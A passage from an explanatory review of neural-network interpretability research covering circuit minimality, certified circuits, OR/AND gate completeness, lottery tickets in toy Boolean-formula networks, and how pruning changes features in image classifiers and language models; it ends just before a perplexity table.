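Even subset-minimality does not determine how the answer is computed. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no nodes, yet both are correct on every input. The first reads x₂ directly, while the second recovers it by cancelling x₁ out of x₁ ⊕ x₂.

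The stronger kinds take more work to find. For a graph with n parts, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n tests. Repeated passes guarantee a locally minimal circuit but can take about n² tests. A single pass of n tests finds a subset-minimal circuit if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a sufficient circuit always leaves it sufficient. The toy network does not meet this condition, because {v₁} is sufficient but {v₁, v₂} is not.

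A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suspects that similar cancellations occur in large networks. If a network has enough nodes, a mask can remove important ones whose effects cancel, and the network can still produce the right answer. The commenter recommends ablating many subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary, instead of always ablating all of them.

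To find cardinally minimal circuits, Hadad and colleagues use "blocking sets", groups of parts from which every sufficient circuit must contain at least one. Under a monotonic test, the smallest collection of parts that includes at least one from each blocking set is the smallest sufficient circuit. Finding it can take impractically long in the worst case. In their experiments, they considered only blocking sets of up to three parts, which gave a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly that size, so no smaller sufficient circuit existed.

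### What a verifier can certify

Most methods check a circuit on a finite sample of inputs, so it might fail on an input only slightly different from those tested. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a network can output. They join the full network to a copy of the circuit and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof can cover every input within a small distance of the given examples. It can also cover every value the ablated parts could take as the input varies within that distance, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of ablation.

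They compared greedy searches with and without proofs over nearby inputs, using zero ablation in both. The networks were small image classifiers, and the parts were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary circuits that held for all nearby inputs | Average size, ordinary and certified | Average time, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
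| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits held, by construction, and were only slightly larger. In a separate test, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held for all the replacement values considered. Certifying a circuit took up to 90 minutes.

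When the proof covers both nearby inputs and replacement values, the sufficiency test can be monotonic. This requires that the replacement values cover at least the same inputs and that values from different inputs can be freely combined. If the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. But current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and the proof covers only the circuit's outputs, so it doesn't show whether the full network computes them in the same way.

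### What a minimal circuit leaves out

When a network has two working routes to the same answer, as the one with the copied unit did, a minimal circuit needs only one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if either node is 1. The network therefore outputs X.

With zero ablation, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the correct output on every input. Minimality rules out {A, B}, the only one that includes everything the network uses. It gives no reason to choose between {A} and {B}, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

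We can distinguish them with another intervention. If we force A to be 1 when X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Forcing B to be 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} predicts the full network's behaviour under all these interventions. In this example we know which interventions to try, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

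In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to three types of connection, which they call gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their separate contributions.

They also distinguish two directions of intervention. Noising starts from the original prompt and replaces activations with corrupted ones, as ACDC and Edge Pruning normally do. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the original activations. Each direction misses a different type of gate:

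| Gate | Edges found by noising | Edges found by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All | One or none |
| OR | One or none | All |
| ADDER | All | All |

Suppose A and B are on for the original prompt and off for the corrupted one. If they feed an OR gate, turning off A changes nothing while B is still on, so A appears unnecessary under noising. Once A is off, B becomes necessary. ACDC and Edge Pruning therefore each keep one of the two edges. Which one depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning. EAP keeps neither, because it scores each edge with all the others intact.

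With denoising, both inputs to an OR gate are initially off, and restoring either one turns the output on, so the search finds both. Restoring an input is the same intervention as forcing A to be 1 when X is 0. With an AND gate, the search finds neither input, because restoring one has no effect while the other is off.

The smallest circuit that reproduces the output therefore contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the network destroys the behaviour. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

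Their remedy is to intervene in both directions, noising and denoising. For ACDC, they add the two effects of removing an edge before comparing the total with the threshold. For Edge Pruning, they learn two masks separately and average them. Comparing the noising and denoising circuits also suggests each edge's gate type. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

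Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with three language tasks. Removing the combined circuits damaged the behaviour more than removing noising circuits with the same number of edges. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. In the circuit for indirect object identification, OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as backups would, while AND gates joined components with different functions.

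The edge labels are less certain than the existence of backups. If one direction yields many more edges than the other, ADDER edges can be mislabelled as AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues kept the two counts about equal. The share of each type also depended on the search method. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of each type, while Edge Pruning produced mostly ADDER edges.

For both ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits reproduced the full network's outputs about as well as circuits found by noising alone, so comparing outputs would not have revealed that the noising circuits were missing backups.

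## A small model in which both the ticket and the features can be seen

It is hard to check whether pruning keeps a network's features, because researchers rarely have a full list of them. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) avoid this problem by using networks small enough that the features can be read from the weights. They conclude that a winning ticket preserves a collection of partly formed features, and that more than one mask can preserve this collection.

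### Boolean formulas and sign codes

The networks learn Boolean formulas such as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₆ AND x₇ AND x₈) OR …

Every variable is 0 or 1. Each bracket is a clause of four variables, and the answer is yes when all the variables in at least one clause are 1. The network has one hidden layer and one output unit, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden activations. The features to look for are the clauses, since the answer depends only on whether any of them is satisfied.

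A hidden unit can detect the first clause with four equal weights and a negative offset:

h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

If its output weight is positive, this unit pushes the answer towards yes. Bebchuk and Shavit call its sign pattern 4P, for four positive weights. Units with negative output weights push the answer towards no, and their usual pattern is 3N1P, with three negative weights and one positive:

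h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄)

| Variables of the clause | 4P unit | 3N1P unit |
|---|---|---|
| All four on | 1 | 0 |
| Only x₁ off | 0 | 1 |
| Only x₄ off | 0 | 0 |
| All four off | 0 | 1 |

The 3N1P unit responds when x₁, x₂ or x₃ is the only input missing, but not when x₄ is. Covering that case requires another unit with its positive weight on a different input.

These patterns come from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). They call the set of hidden units that compute one clause its feature channel, and they call the patterns feature-channel codes. In networks with 64 hidden units trained on four clauses, they found about 14 units with a 4P code for each clause. If half the units had positive output weights and the signs were random, the expected number would be about two per clause.

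Channels overlap, so most units serve several clauses. In a network with 16 hidden units and eight two-variable clauses, the clause x₃ AND x₁₁ had a channel of six units, one of which also responded to three other clauses. When x₃ and x₄, which belong to different clauses, are both on, only two units with positive output weights respond strongly to both. The output unit can therefore distinguish a satisfied clause from a chance combination by how many units respond, with help from the units with negative output weights. This network had enough units to give each clause its own, but Adler and colleagues suggest that training found a shared arrangement because there are many more shared arrangements than separate ones.

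There is a limit to how many codes a network can hold. With j hidden units, ℓ variables and k clauses, about half the units have positive output weights, and about half of each unit's weights are positive. That leaves jℓ/4 positive weights for 4P codes. Each code needs four of them, so the average number of codes per clause is at most about

jℓ / (16k)

With 32 of each, the limit is two. Trained networks reached this limit but could not go far beyond it, and they began to make errors once the average fell below about two. Adding clauses past that point did not lead them to solve the task in a different way.

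### How a mask changes the features

So far each weight has belonged to one variable. In most real networks, the inputs reach the first layer already mixed together, and Bebchuk and Shavit reproduce this with an embedding, a matrix C₀ that spreads each variable over all the input coordinates. In most of their experiments C₀ is fixed. The first-layer weights W₁ then act on the mixed coordinates, so the signs in W₁ no longer show the codes. Multiplying the two matrices recovers them:

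C₁ = W₁C₀

Each row of C₁ belongs to one hidden unit, and each entry in that row is the total effect of one variable on the unit before the offset is added. The product is exact because there is no nonlinear step between the embedding and the first layer.

Adler and colleagues had already shown that raw weights can be misleading. In one of their networks, W₁ looked random, and the largest weights of one hidden unit were in columns 2 and 15. They found from C₁ that the unit coded for x₂ AND x₁₂ and for x₀ AND x₉, and that those two weights were large because of the embedding. Magnitude pruning therefore relies on weight sizes, which the embedding distorts.

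A four-variable example shows what pruning does to a row of C₁. Let C₀ be a Hadamard matrix, a grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular:

(1, 1, 1, 1)
(1, −1, 1, −1)
(1, 1, −1, −1)
(1, −1, −1, 1)

Suppose a hidden unit has the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.25 and −0.2. We multiply each weight by its row of the matrix and add the results, which gives the feature row (0.85, 0.65, 0.75, −0.25). The last entry has the wrong sign for 4P, so the distance to that code, which is the number of signs that would have to change, is 1. Now delete some of the weights:

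| Weights kept | Feature row | Distance to 4P |
|---|---|---|
| All four | (0.85, 0.65, 0.75, −0.25) | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2) | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.25 | (0.55, −0.05, 0.05, −0.55) | 2 |

Keeping the two largest weights creates a 4P code that the unpruned row did not have, without any training. A different pair creates the same code, and a third pair moves the row further away. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore reject the picture of a ticket as a finished circuit that was already sitting in the initial weights. The mask changes every entry of the row, because each deleted weight takes a whole row of the embedding with it. (The same effect may help to explain how some masks over untrained weights work.)

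To predict how much a weight helps a code, Bebchuk and Shavit calculate its coupling. They take the weight's row of the embedding, multiply each entry by the sign the code requires there, and add up the results. For 4P, the first weight in the example has a coupling of 4, and the other three have a coupling of 0. The entries of the feature row therefore add up to 4 × 0.5 = 2, whichever of the other weights the mask keeps. Those weights only change how the total is distributed across the row, which is why removing some of them could fix the negative entry. The second-largest weight contributes nothing to the total, so size alone is a poor guide to what a weight does for a code. A weight can also support one clause and interfere with another, since it affects every variable.

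### A ticket as a set of locations

Bebchuk and Shavit define a location as a pair of one hidden unit (a row of C₁) and one clause. A network with 32 hidden units and eight clauses has 256 locations, and each may or may not hold a code. Their definition of a ticket then works as follows:

1. Train the dense network, and record which clauses end up with which codes, ignoring the rows they are in.
2. Choose a mask M that keeps at most a fraction S of the first-layer weights. Apply it to the starting weights to which they will be rewound, and compute the new feature matrix (M ⊙ W₁)C₀.
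3. Call a location visible if its four entries are within r sign changes of a code recorded for that clause, and if the remaining weights contribute at least η towards that code.
4. Retrain with the mask fixed. If the test error is at most ε above the dense network's, the set of visible locations is a feature-space ticket.

The ticket is the set of locations, and Bebchuk and Shavit call any mask that produces it a witness. In the example above, keeping the weights 0.5 and 0.3 makes the same location visible as keeping 0.5 and 0.25. If both masks also retrain well, they are two witnesses to the same ticket, even though they share only one weight.

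Under the definition, the visible locations of any mask that retrains well count as a ticket, even if they are not the reason the mask works. The case for the definition depends on experiments that compare the visible locations of good and bad masks.

In the run that Bebchuk and Shavit illustrate, the dense network's accuracy was 0.978, and masking lowered it to 0.725. With the same mask and rewound weights, accuracy was 0.856, and retraining raised it to 0.963. The subnetwork is therefore sufficient only after retraining, and its final codes come partly from that retraining.

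### Three ways to spend 256 weights

To find out how much the choice of mask matters, Bebchuk and Shavit compared networks with the same number of first-layer weights. The first had 16 hidden units with all their weights, which is 16 × 16 = 256. The others had 32 hidden units with half of their weights, which is also 256. One of these used a random mask. For the other, the researchers trained a dense network with 32 hidden units, kept the weights whose removal would do the most estimated damage, and rewound them. The results are averages over five random seeds and three embeddings:

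| First layer | Weights | Accuracy | Final codes | Share of the large dense network's codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units, dense | 256 | 0.707 | 46 | |
| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 98 | 0.20 |
| 32 units, ticket rewound to the start | 256 | 0.767 | 107 | 0.53 |
| 32 units, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 104.5 | 0.54 |
| 32 units, dense | 512 | 0.771 | 105.5 | |

Even a random mask beat the small dense network. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, 2025) had found the same effect by splitting each unit of a partly trained network into several units and dividing its weights among them. With eight hidden units and eight clauses, their dense network reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting each unit in two at random raised this to 88.7%, and a split that kept each clause's weights together raised it to 99.4%.

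Random splitting helps because it reduces collisions. Two four-variable clauses collide in a unit that has weights for all eight of their variables. If each new unit keeps a random half of the inputs, the chance that it keeps all eight is about (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. There are twice as many units, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. Some units still keep all four variables of each clause, since that requires only four inputs in one unit.

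The second improvement, from 0.736 to 0.767, comes from the choice of which weights the mask keeps. It is about four times the standard error of either figure, and it brings the ticket almost level with a dense network that has twice as many weights. Bebchuk and Shavit also tested a pruned network that kept its trained weights and continued training. This network is not a lottery ticket, because its weights were not rewound, but it reached 0.790, so rewinding discards something useful.

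The ticket ended up with only slightly more codes than the random mask, but it recovered 53% of the dense network's codes, while the random mask recovered 20%. Bebchuk and Shavit counted a code as recovered only if the pruned network had the same code for the same clause in the same row. Only about 10% of the codes that appeared in either pruned network appeared in both.

Part of this difference was visible before retraining. Bebchuk and Shavit call a location a near-code if it is at most one sign away from a suitable code. Near-codes are common even in random weights, since 5 of the 16 possible sign patterns are within one sign of 4P. The random mask and the ticket started with almost the same share of them, but in different places:

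| Share of near-codes before retraining | Random mask | Ticket rewound to the start |
|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.370 | 0.371 |
| Locations that became codes in the same network | 0.546 | 0.693 |
| Locations of the dense network's codes | 0.456 | 0.666 |

The ticket's mask leaves near-codes at the locations where codes later form. Rewinding to epoch 10 instead of the start raises the share at those locations from 0.693 to 0.789, because by then training has moved some of the weights in the right direction. Within each pruned network, the locations that became codes also started closer to being codes than other locations did, and improved much faster during retraining.

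These comparisons are correlational. The mask came from a trained network whose weights already contained the finished codes, so we would expect it to favour the places where they were. The mask could improve accuracy for some other reason and preserve codes as a side effect.

Kong, Adler and Shavit (2026) tested this more directly in an earlier workshop paper, *The feature-space alignment hypothesis for neural network sparsity*. They found that ordinary pruning stopped working at about the point where the feature matrix diverged from the dense network's. They then used optimisation to choose sparse weights that kept the feature matrix close to the original, without requiring those weights to be a subset of the old ones. With the same amount of retraining, these networks recovered their accuracy at sparsities where ordinary pruning had failed, on both logic and vision tasks. Preserving the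 features was therefore enough to restore accuracy, even when the original weights were not kept. This does not show that a network has to keep the old features to do well, since it might find others.

### Why codes move and why some are lost

A recovery rate of 53% means that almost half of the dense network's codes were missing from their original rows, but many of them had moved to other rows. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore use a second test, family recall, which checks whether the same code for the same clause appears in any row. Family recall was higher than same-row recall for every embedding and number of clauses, and the gap was widest when there were many clauses.

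A code can move because the output unit only adds up the activations of the hidden units. If two units have the same output weight, either can detect a clause, as long as enough units detect it and their other functions don't interfere too much. A mask can also remove weights that the original row needed while leaving a suitable set in another row, where retraining then strengthens the code.

However, family recall can easily be high by chance. If 16 hidden units had positive output weights and the signs in C₁ were random, a given clause would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching 4P in each of those rows, and so about a 64% chance of matching in at least one. High family recall is therefore weaker evidence that the ticket preserved something than equally high recall in the original row. The gap between the ticket and the random mask in the strict test is stronger evidence, because the random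 mask could have done as well as the ticket if chance were enough.

During dense training, some near-codes became exact codes and others disappeared, mostly in rows that already had many near-codes. Bebchuk and Shavit attribute this to competition under superposition. If half the signs in a row of 16 variables are positive, the row has about eight positive entries, enough for two 4P codes that share no variables. A third clause would need more positive entries, and the unit would become worse at distinguishing four variables of one clause from four variables spread across several clauses. Training tends to eliminate one of the candidate codes as a result.

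A clause that loses its place in a crowded row can gain one elsewhere. Some locations that looked unpromising at first quickly became exact codes, in some cases after other rows had dropped competing candidates. Where codes end up therefore depends on the whole layer, and a location's own distance to a code only partly predicts the outcome.

### Choosing weights by their features

If tickets consist of near-codes in the right places, it should be possible to find them by looking for near-codes early in training. Bebchuk and Shavit tried three rules for this. One ranks locations by how close they are to a code, another also uses how far they have moved towards it since training began, and the third combines the two kinds of information. To turn each ranking into a mask, the procedure works down from the best location, keeping the weights that contribute most to each location's code, measured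 by size multiplied by coupling, until each row has reached its limit.

They compared these rules with magnitude pruning at the same point in training, and with existing methods that score individual weights by their gradients. The tests covered two network sizes, three numbers of clauses, three levels of sparsity and six points in the first 20 epochs. The feature-based rules did better in most of the comparisons, both in final accuracy and in the number of exact codes. They beat magnitude pruning narrowly in accuracy but substantially in the number of exact codes.

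Two masks can produce networks with similar accuracy but quite different sets of codes, because more than one arrangement of codes solves the same formula. Accuracy after retraining is therefore not a reliable sign that a mask has kept the dense network's arrangement, which matters for anyone who wants to use a pruned network to study features.

Magnitude pruning caught up in accuracy when applied later in training. Bebchuk and Shavit attribute this to training gradually enlarging the weights that support codes, so that the size of the weights comes to reflect the features. This would explain why magnitude pruning can succeed without using any information about features, as long as it is applied late enough in training. Lottery-ticket pruning meets this condition because it chooses its mask at the end of training.

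A mask's performance also depended on the weights it was applied to. Masks from the end of dense training performed best when the remaining weights were reset to their starting values. With new random weights, they lost part of this advantage, while the feature-based rules became more competitive because they could produce a new mask suited to those weights. Frankle and Carbin's reinitialised tickets showed a similar loss. In other comparisons, a feature-based mask gave better accuracy or more codes than a mask based on initial weight size, even though it overlapped less with the mask from the end of training. The overlap between two masks is therefore a poor measure of whether they preserve the same features.

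Bebchuk and Shavit do not present their rules as practical pruning methods. The step from locations to weights remains a weak point, because different ways of doing it gave similar accuracy but very different numbers of codes. The choice of rule also mattered less in larger networks. With 128 to 256 hidden units, all the methods they compared came close to perfect accuracy, probably because there were enough rows for many arrangements to work.

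### How far the result might generalise

Bebchuk and Shavit expect that in other networks, too, a mask creates a new set of starting features and retraining develops some of them into finished ones. They do not expect the 4P and 3N1P codes to appear in every architecture, since these suit formulas with four-variable clauses. Even in their own networks, tickets for formulas with overlapping clauses contained mixed sign patterns that the standard codes do not fully explain.

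Studying a larger network would also require another way to identify its features. The product W₁C₀ works for the first layer, but later layers receive activations that have already passed through a nonlinear step. Adler and colleagues outline a way to work through a network one layer at a time, but do not yet have a method for the steps after the first. Bebchuk and Shavit suggest using sparse autoencoders or similar tools, but any errors in the candidate features these tools produce would also affect measurements of what pruning preserved.

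The toy model's task and features are also unusually closely linked. The researchers wrote the formula, so they knew which clauses to look for, and a network must respond to those clauses in some way to get every answer right. Finding the same clauses before and after pruning is therefore less surprising than it would be in a network that could solve its task using several unrelated sets of features.

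Even on Boolean formulas, a network does not always use the features researchers expect. Adler and colleagues trained networks on formulas of the opposite form, such as (x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂), and expected each hidden unit to detect that at least one variable of a pair was on. Instead, the hidden units detected that both variables of a pair were off, and this pushed the output toward "no". Both descriptions give the same answer on every input, so the researchers had to inspect the weights to find out which one the network used.

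## What happens to the features of full-size networks when they are pruned

Researchers have no list of features to look for in image classifiers and language models, so they have measured features in various ways before and after pruning. Their findings depend heavily on the measure used and on whether they separated the effects of removing weights from those of the retraining that usually follows.

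### Units that keep their concepts

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) started from three hypotheses about how pruning affects a network's interpretability. Pruning might have no effect until accuracy falls, improve interpretability by removing weights that obscure a simpler function, or reduce it by forcing the network to pack the same concepts into fewer weights.

Their test was network dissection, which checks whether single units of an image classifier respond to things that people have names for. It uses images in which every pixel has labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, it marks the places where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%, and compares them with the pixels that carry a given label:

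overlap = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels either marked or labelled

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept is above 0.05, which is a lenient threshold. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 300 are in both groups, the overlap is 300 of the 3,700 pixels in either group, or about 0.08, so the unit counts as a dog detector.

Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the lottery-ticket procedure with rewinding to an early step. (They write that they removed the weights with "the highest magnitudes", but they evidently meant the lowest, since the methods they cite remove the smallest weights.) They examined the 2,048 units in the last group of layers. The number of interpretable units held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, after eight rounds of pruning, and then declined along with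 accuracy. Detectors for objects and scenes were less stable than those for simpler concepts. The results supported the hypothesis that pruning and interpretability are unrelated, and gave no sign that pruning makes a network easier to interpret.

The total could stay steady even if every unit changed what it detected, so Frankle and Bau also followed individual units. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Together, these figures imply that about 56% of the original detectors kept their concept.

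It is unclear how much of this consistency comes from the mask. Each ticket started from the same early weights as the dense network, so some units may have kept their concepts for that reason alone. Frankle and Bau did not retrain the dense network from those early weights, which would have shown how many units change their concept without pruning. Network dissection also tests only the predictive half of the definition of a feature, because it never changes a unit to see how the output responds.

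### A control for retraining

In a study of vision transformers, Zhang pruned copies of DeiT-III, an ImageNet classifier, to 70% and 90% sparsity and finetuned them for two epochs with the masks fixed. As a control, Zhang finetuned another copy the same way without pruning it.

Most of the pruned copies were made with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the activation it receives. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 4 contributes about 2 to the next unit, while a weight of 1 with a typical input of 0.5 contributes about 0.5. Wanda would remove the second weight because it contributes less, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the first because it is smaller.

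| Measure | Dense | Dense, finetuned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Class separation by units | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Class separation by autoencoder latents | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not measured |
| Modularity gap of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

Class separation measures how well a unit's activation distinguishes images of one class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each class, Zhang averaged it over the 50 units in the last block with the largest estimated effect on that class. The score fell from 0.853 to 0.791 in the network pruned to 70%, but it fell slightly more, to 0.773, in the control, which was finetuned without pruning. The fall is therefore not evidence of damage from pruning. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score further than finetuning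 alone did, so there is no general rule about how pruning affects single units.

The score for sparse autoencoder latents declines slightly, and finetuning and pruning each account for about half of the decline. A second autoencoder trained on the dense network gave the same score as the first, so the decline is probably not noise from autoencoder training. However, between 68% and 86% of the latents in these autoencoders never fired, and the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned networks' activations less well. The scores therefore depend on the autoencoder's quality as well as the network's features.

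The modularity gap is the only measure on which pruning made the networks look simpler. Zhang treated each MLP block as a graph whose edges are weights, and used a clustering algorithm to split the units into 12 groups with as little connection between groups as possible. The gap is how much less connection there is between groups than in copies of the network with shuffled weights. Pruning to 70% doubled the gap, and pruning to 90% nearly quadrupled it. When Zhang shuffled only the remaining weights among their own positions, the gap for the 70% network was 0.33 instead of 0.54. Most of the added structure therefore comes from which weights are missing rather than from the values of those left.

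Class circuits were larger on average in the pruned networks than in the dense network, even though the pruned networks' weights were more modular. Among circuits that agreed equally well with their own networks, the dense network's averaged 15.0% of nodes over 100 classes, and those in the four networks pruned with Wanda were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. In a separate comparison, finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58, while magnitude pruning to 70% gave circuits 2.12 points larger than the dense network's. The circuits of different classes also overlapped at least as much as before pruning.

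Circuits in the pruned networks contained far fewer weights than those in the dense network, by a factor of about three at 70% sparsity and nine at 90%. But their share of the network's weights barely changed. A class circuit held 22.8% of the dense network's weights, and between 24% and 25% of the weights that survived pruning. Pruning had thinned the whole network about evenly, so the lower weight count alone is not evidence that it simplified the decisions.

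The size difference is small, and without the LayerNorm clamp Zhang could not tell whether the pruned circuits were larger or smaller. The firmer conclusion is that none of the tests showed a clear reduction in circuit size. Networks that are sparse throughout training, however, do have smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised.

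### Sharper saliency maps

Results from two 2025 studies are more favourable to moderate pruning. Both studies used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's output, but neither compared the pruned networks with an unpruned network that had undergone the same retraining.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, applied lottery-ticket pruning to a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They mapped how important each pixel was to the network's classification. With 10% to 20% of the weights removed, the maps concentrated on fewer pixels. To test the maps, they removed pixels in order of marked importance and measured how quickly the network's accuracy fell. By this test, one type of map was most accurate at 20% pruning and another at 50% to 70%.

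They also looked for concepts, using a method that splits the activations for a class into recurring patterns and shows the image patches where each pattern is strongest. For the class "parachute", the main patterns in the unpruned network were brightly coloured canopies against the sky. These remained at 10% to 20% pruning. From 30% onwards they were increasingly mixed with water, unrelated textures and folds of fabric, and at 70% most of the top patterns were mixed or irrelevant. Accuracy fell only from 84.15% in the unpruned network to 83.99% at 70% pruning.

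This would be a clear case of a subnetwork that is sufficient after retraining but uses different features. But the evidence is thin, because Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and for only one class. Their result also conflicts with Frankle and Bau's finding that interpretable units held steady to much higher sparsity. The two studies used different networks and measures, and a layer could keep its single-unit detectors while the combinations of units that matter for one class change.

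In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each saliency map fell inside the object's outline for two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained on ImageNet. Accuracy and the saliency scores improved together at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and at 25.8% for ResNet-50. ViT-B/32 had no such "sweet spot", and the other transformer had only a partial one.

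They also tested whether pruning makes networks classify images more like people do, using 17 sets of distorted or stylised images that people recognise easily. Accuracy on these images mostly fell as sparsity rose. ResNet-18 improved on silhouettes and on two sets that test the effect of colour, but only at a few sparsity levels. With so many image sets and sparsity levels, a few gains could easily occur by chance.

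A better saliency score does not necessarily mean better features. In the convolutional networks that Cassano and colleagues tested, the scores stayed level or rose even as accuracy fell at high sparsity. Zhang added a control that removes pixels in random order. Pruned transformers lost confidence faster than the dense one both when the pixels marked by the saliency map were removed and when random pixels were removed, so the faster loss alone did not show that their maps were more accurate. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense network to 0.14 at 70% sparsity and 0.01 at 90%. Pruning had made the networks more sensitive to missing pixels, which could also explain part of the improvement that Suwal and colleagues measured.

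### Equal accuracy and unequal damage

All these comparisons take accuracy over the whole test set as the sign that a subnetwork is sufficient. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, showed how much that average can hide. They trained 30 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet at each of several sparsity levels, with magnitude pruning during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall figure:

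| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At the 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the result for 30% pruning is weak. The result for 50% pruning is much stronger, even though overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses in other classes were larger and more concentrated.

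Hooker and colleagues then looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the dense networks. At 90% sparsity, these were about 10% of the test set. They were hard even without pruning, since a dense network classified only 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of these images called for a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the disagreement is over images with no clear right answer.

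Pruning can remove a feature that helps with only a few unusual images while barely changing average accuracy. If the chosen behaviour is "classify ImageNet as accurately as before", a subnetwork without that feature is sufficient, even though it is not sufficient for every class and has only some of the features the dense network used.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) traces the uneven damage to differences between groups in how steep and curved the loss is. It also describes a retraining method that removes most of the disparity. Zhang asked whether pruning harms a class by removing weights from that class's circuit.

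Zhang removed 70% of the transformer's weights in one step, with no finetuning, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the deleted weights that lay inside the class's circuit in the dense network, about 4% of the weights in the transformer's blocks. Pruning had reduced accuracy on the class "American alligator" from 92% to 48%, and restoring these weights returned it to 92%. Over all 100 classes, the restored weights undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, measured by the log probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between randomly chosen nodes undid at most 42%.

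A stricter control matched the restored weights by layer and pruning score. Restoring weights inside the circuit then undid 94% of the damage from Wanda pruning, while restoring equally ranked weights outside it undid 8%. The pruning score therefore does not capture most of what makes a weight important to a particular class, whereas the dense circuits identified connections that the dense network depended on.

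In this experiment, finetuning recovered most of the networks' accuracy at 70% sparsity without restoring any deleted weights. The remaining weights must have changed to compensate, so they cannot be doing only what they did in the dense network.

### Autoencoder features in pruned language models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied three small language models, with one to two billion weights each. They pruned the models without retraining, and trained separate sparse autoencoders on the activations of each dense model and each pruned version. A latent of the dense model "survived" if its direction and that of some latent of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

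Borobia and colleagues divided the dense model's latents into fifths by how often they fired. In almost every condition, the rarest latents survived best, often by a wide margin. The researchers propose that frequent features are vulnerable to pruning because they depend on heavily shared weights, while rare features depend on more specific sets of weights. They describe pruning as a form of feature selection and suggest that rare features may belong to specialised circuits inside a winning ticket.

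A comparison with lottery tickets only makes sense if the pruned models still work. The table gives their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is:

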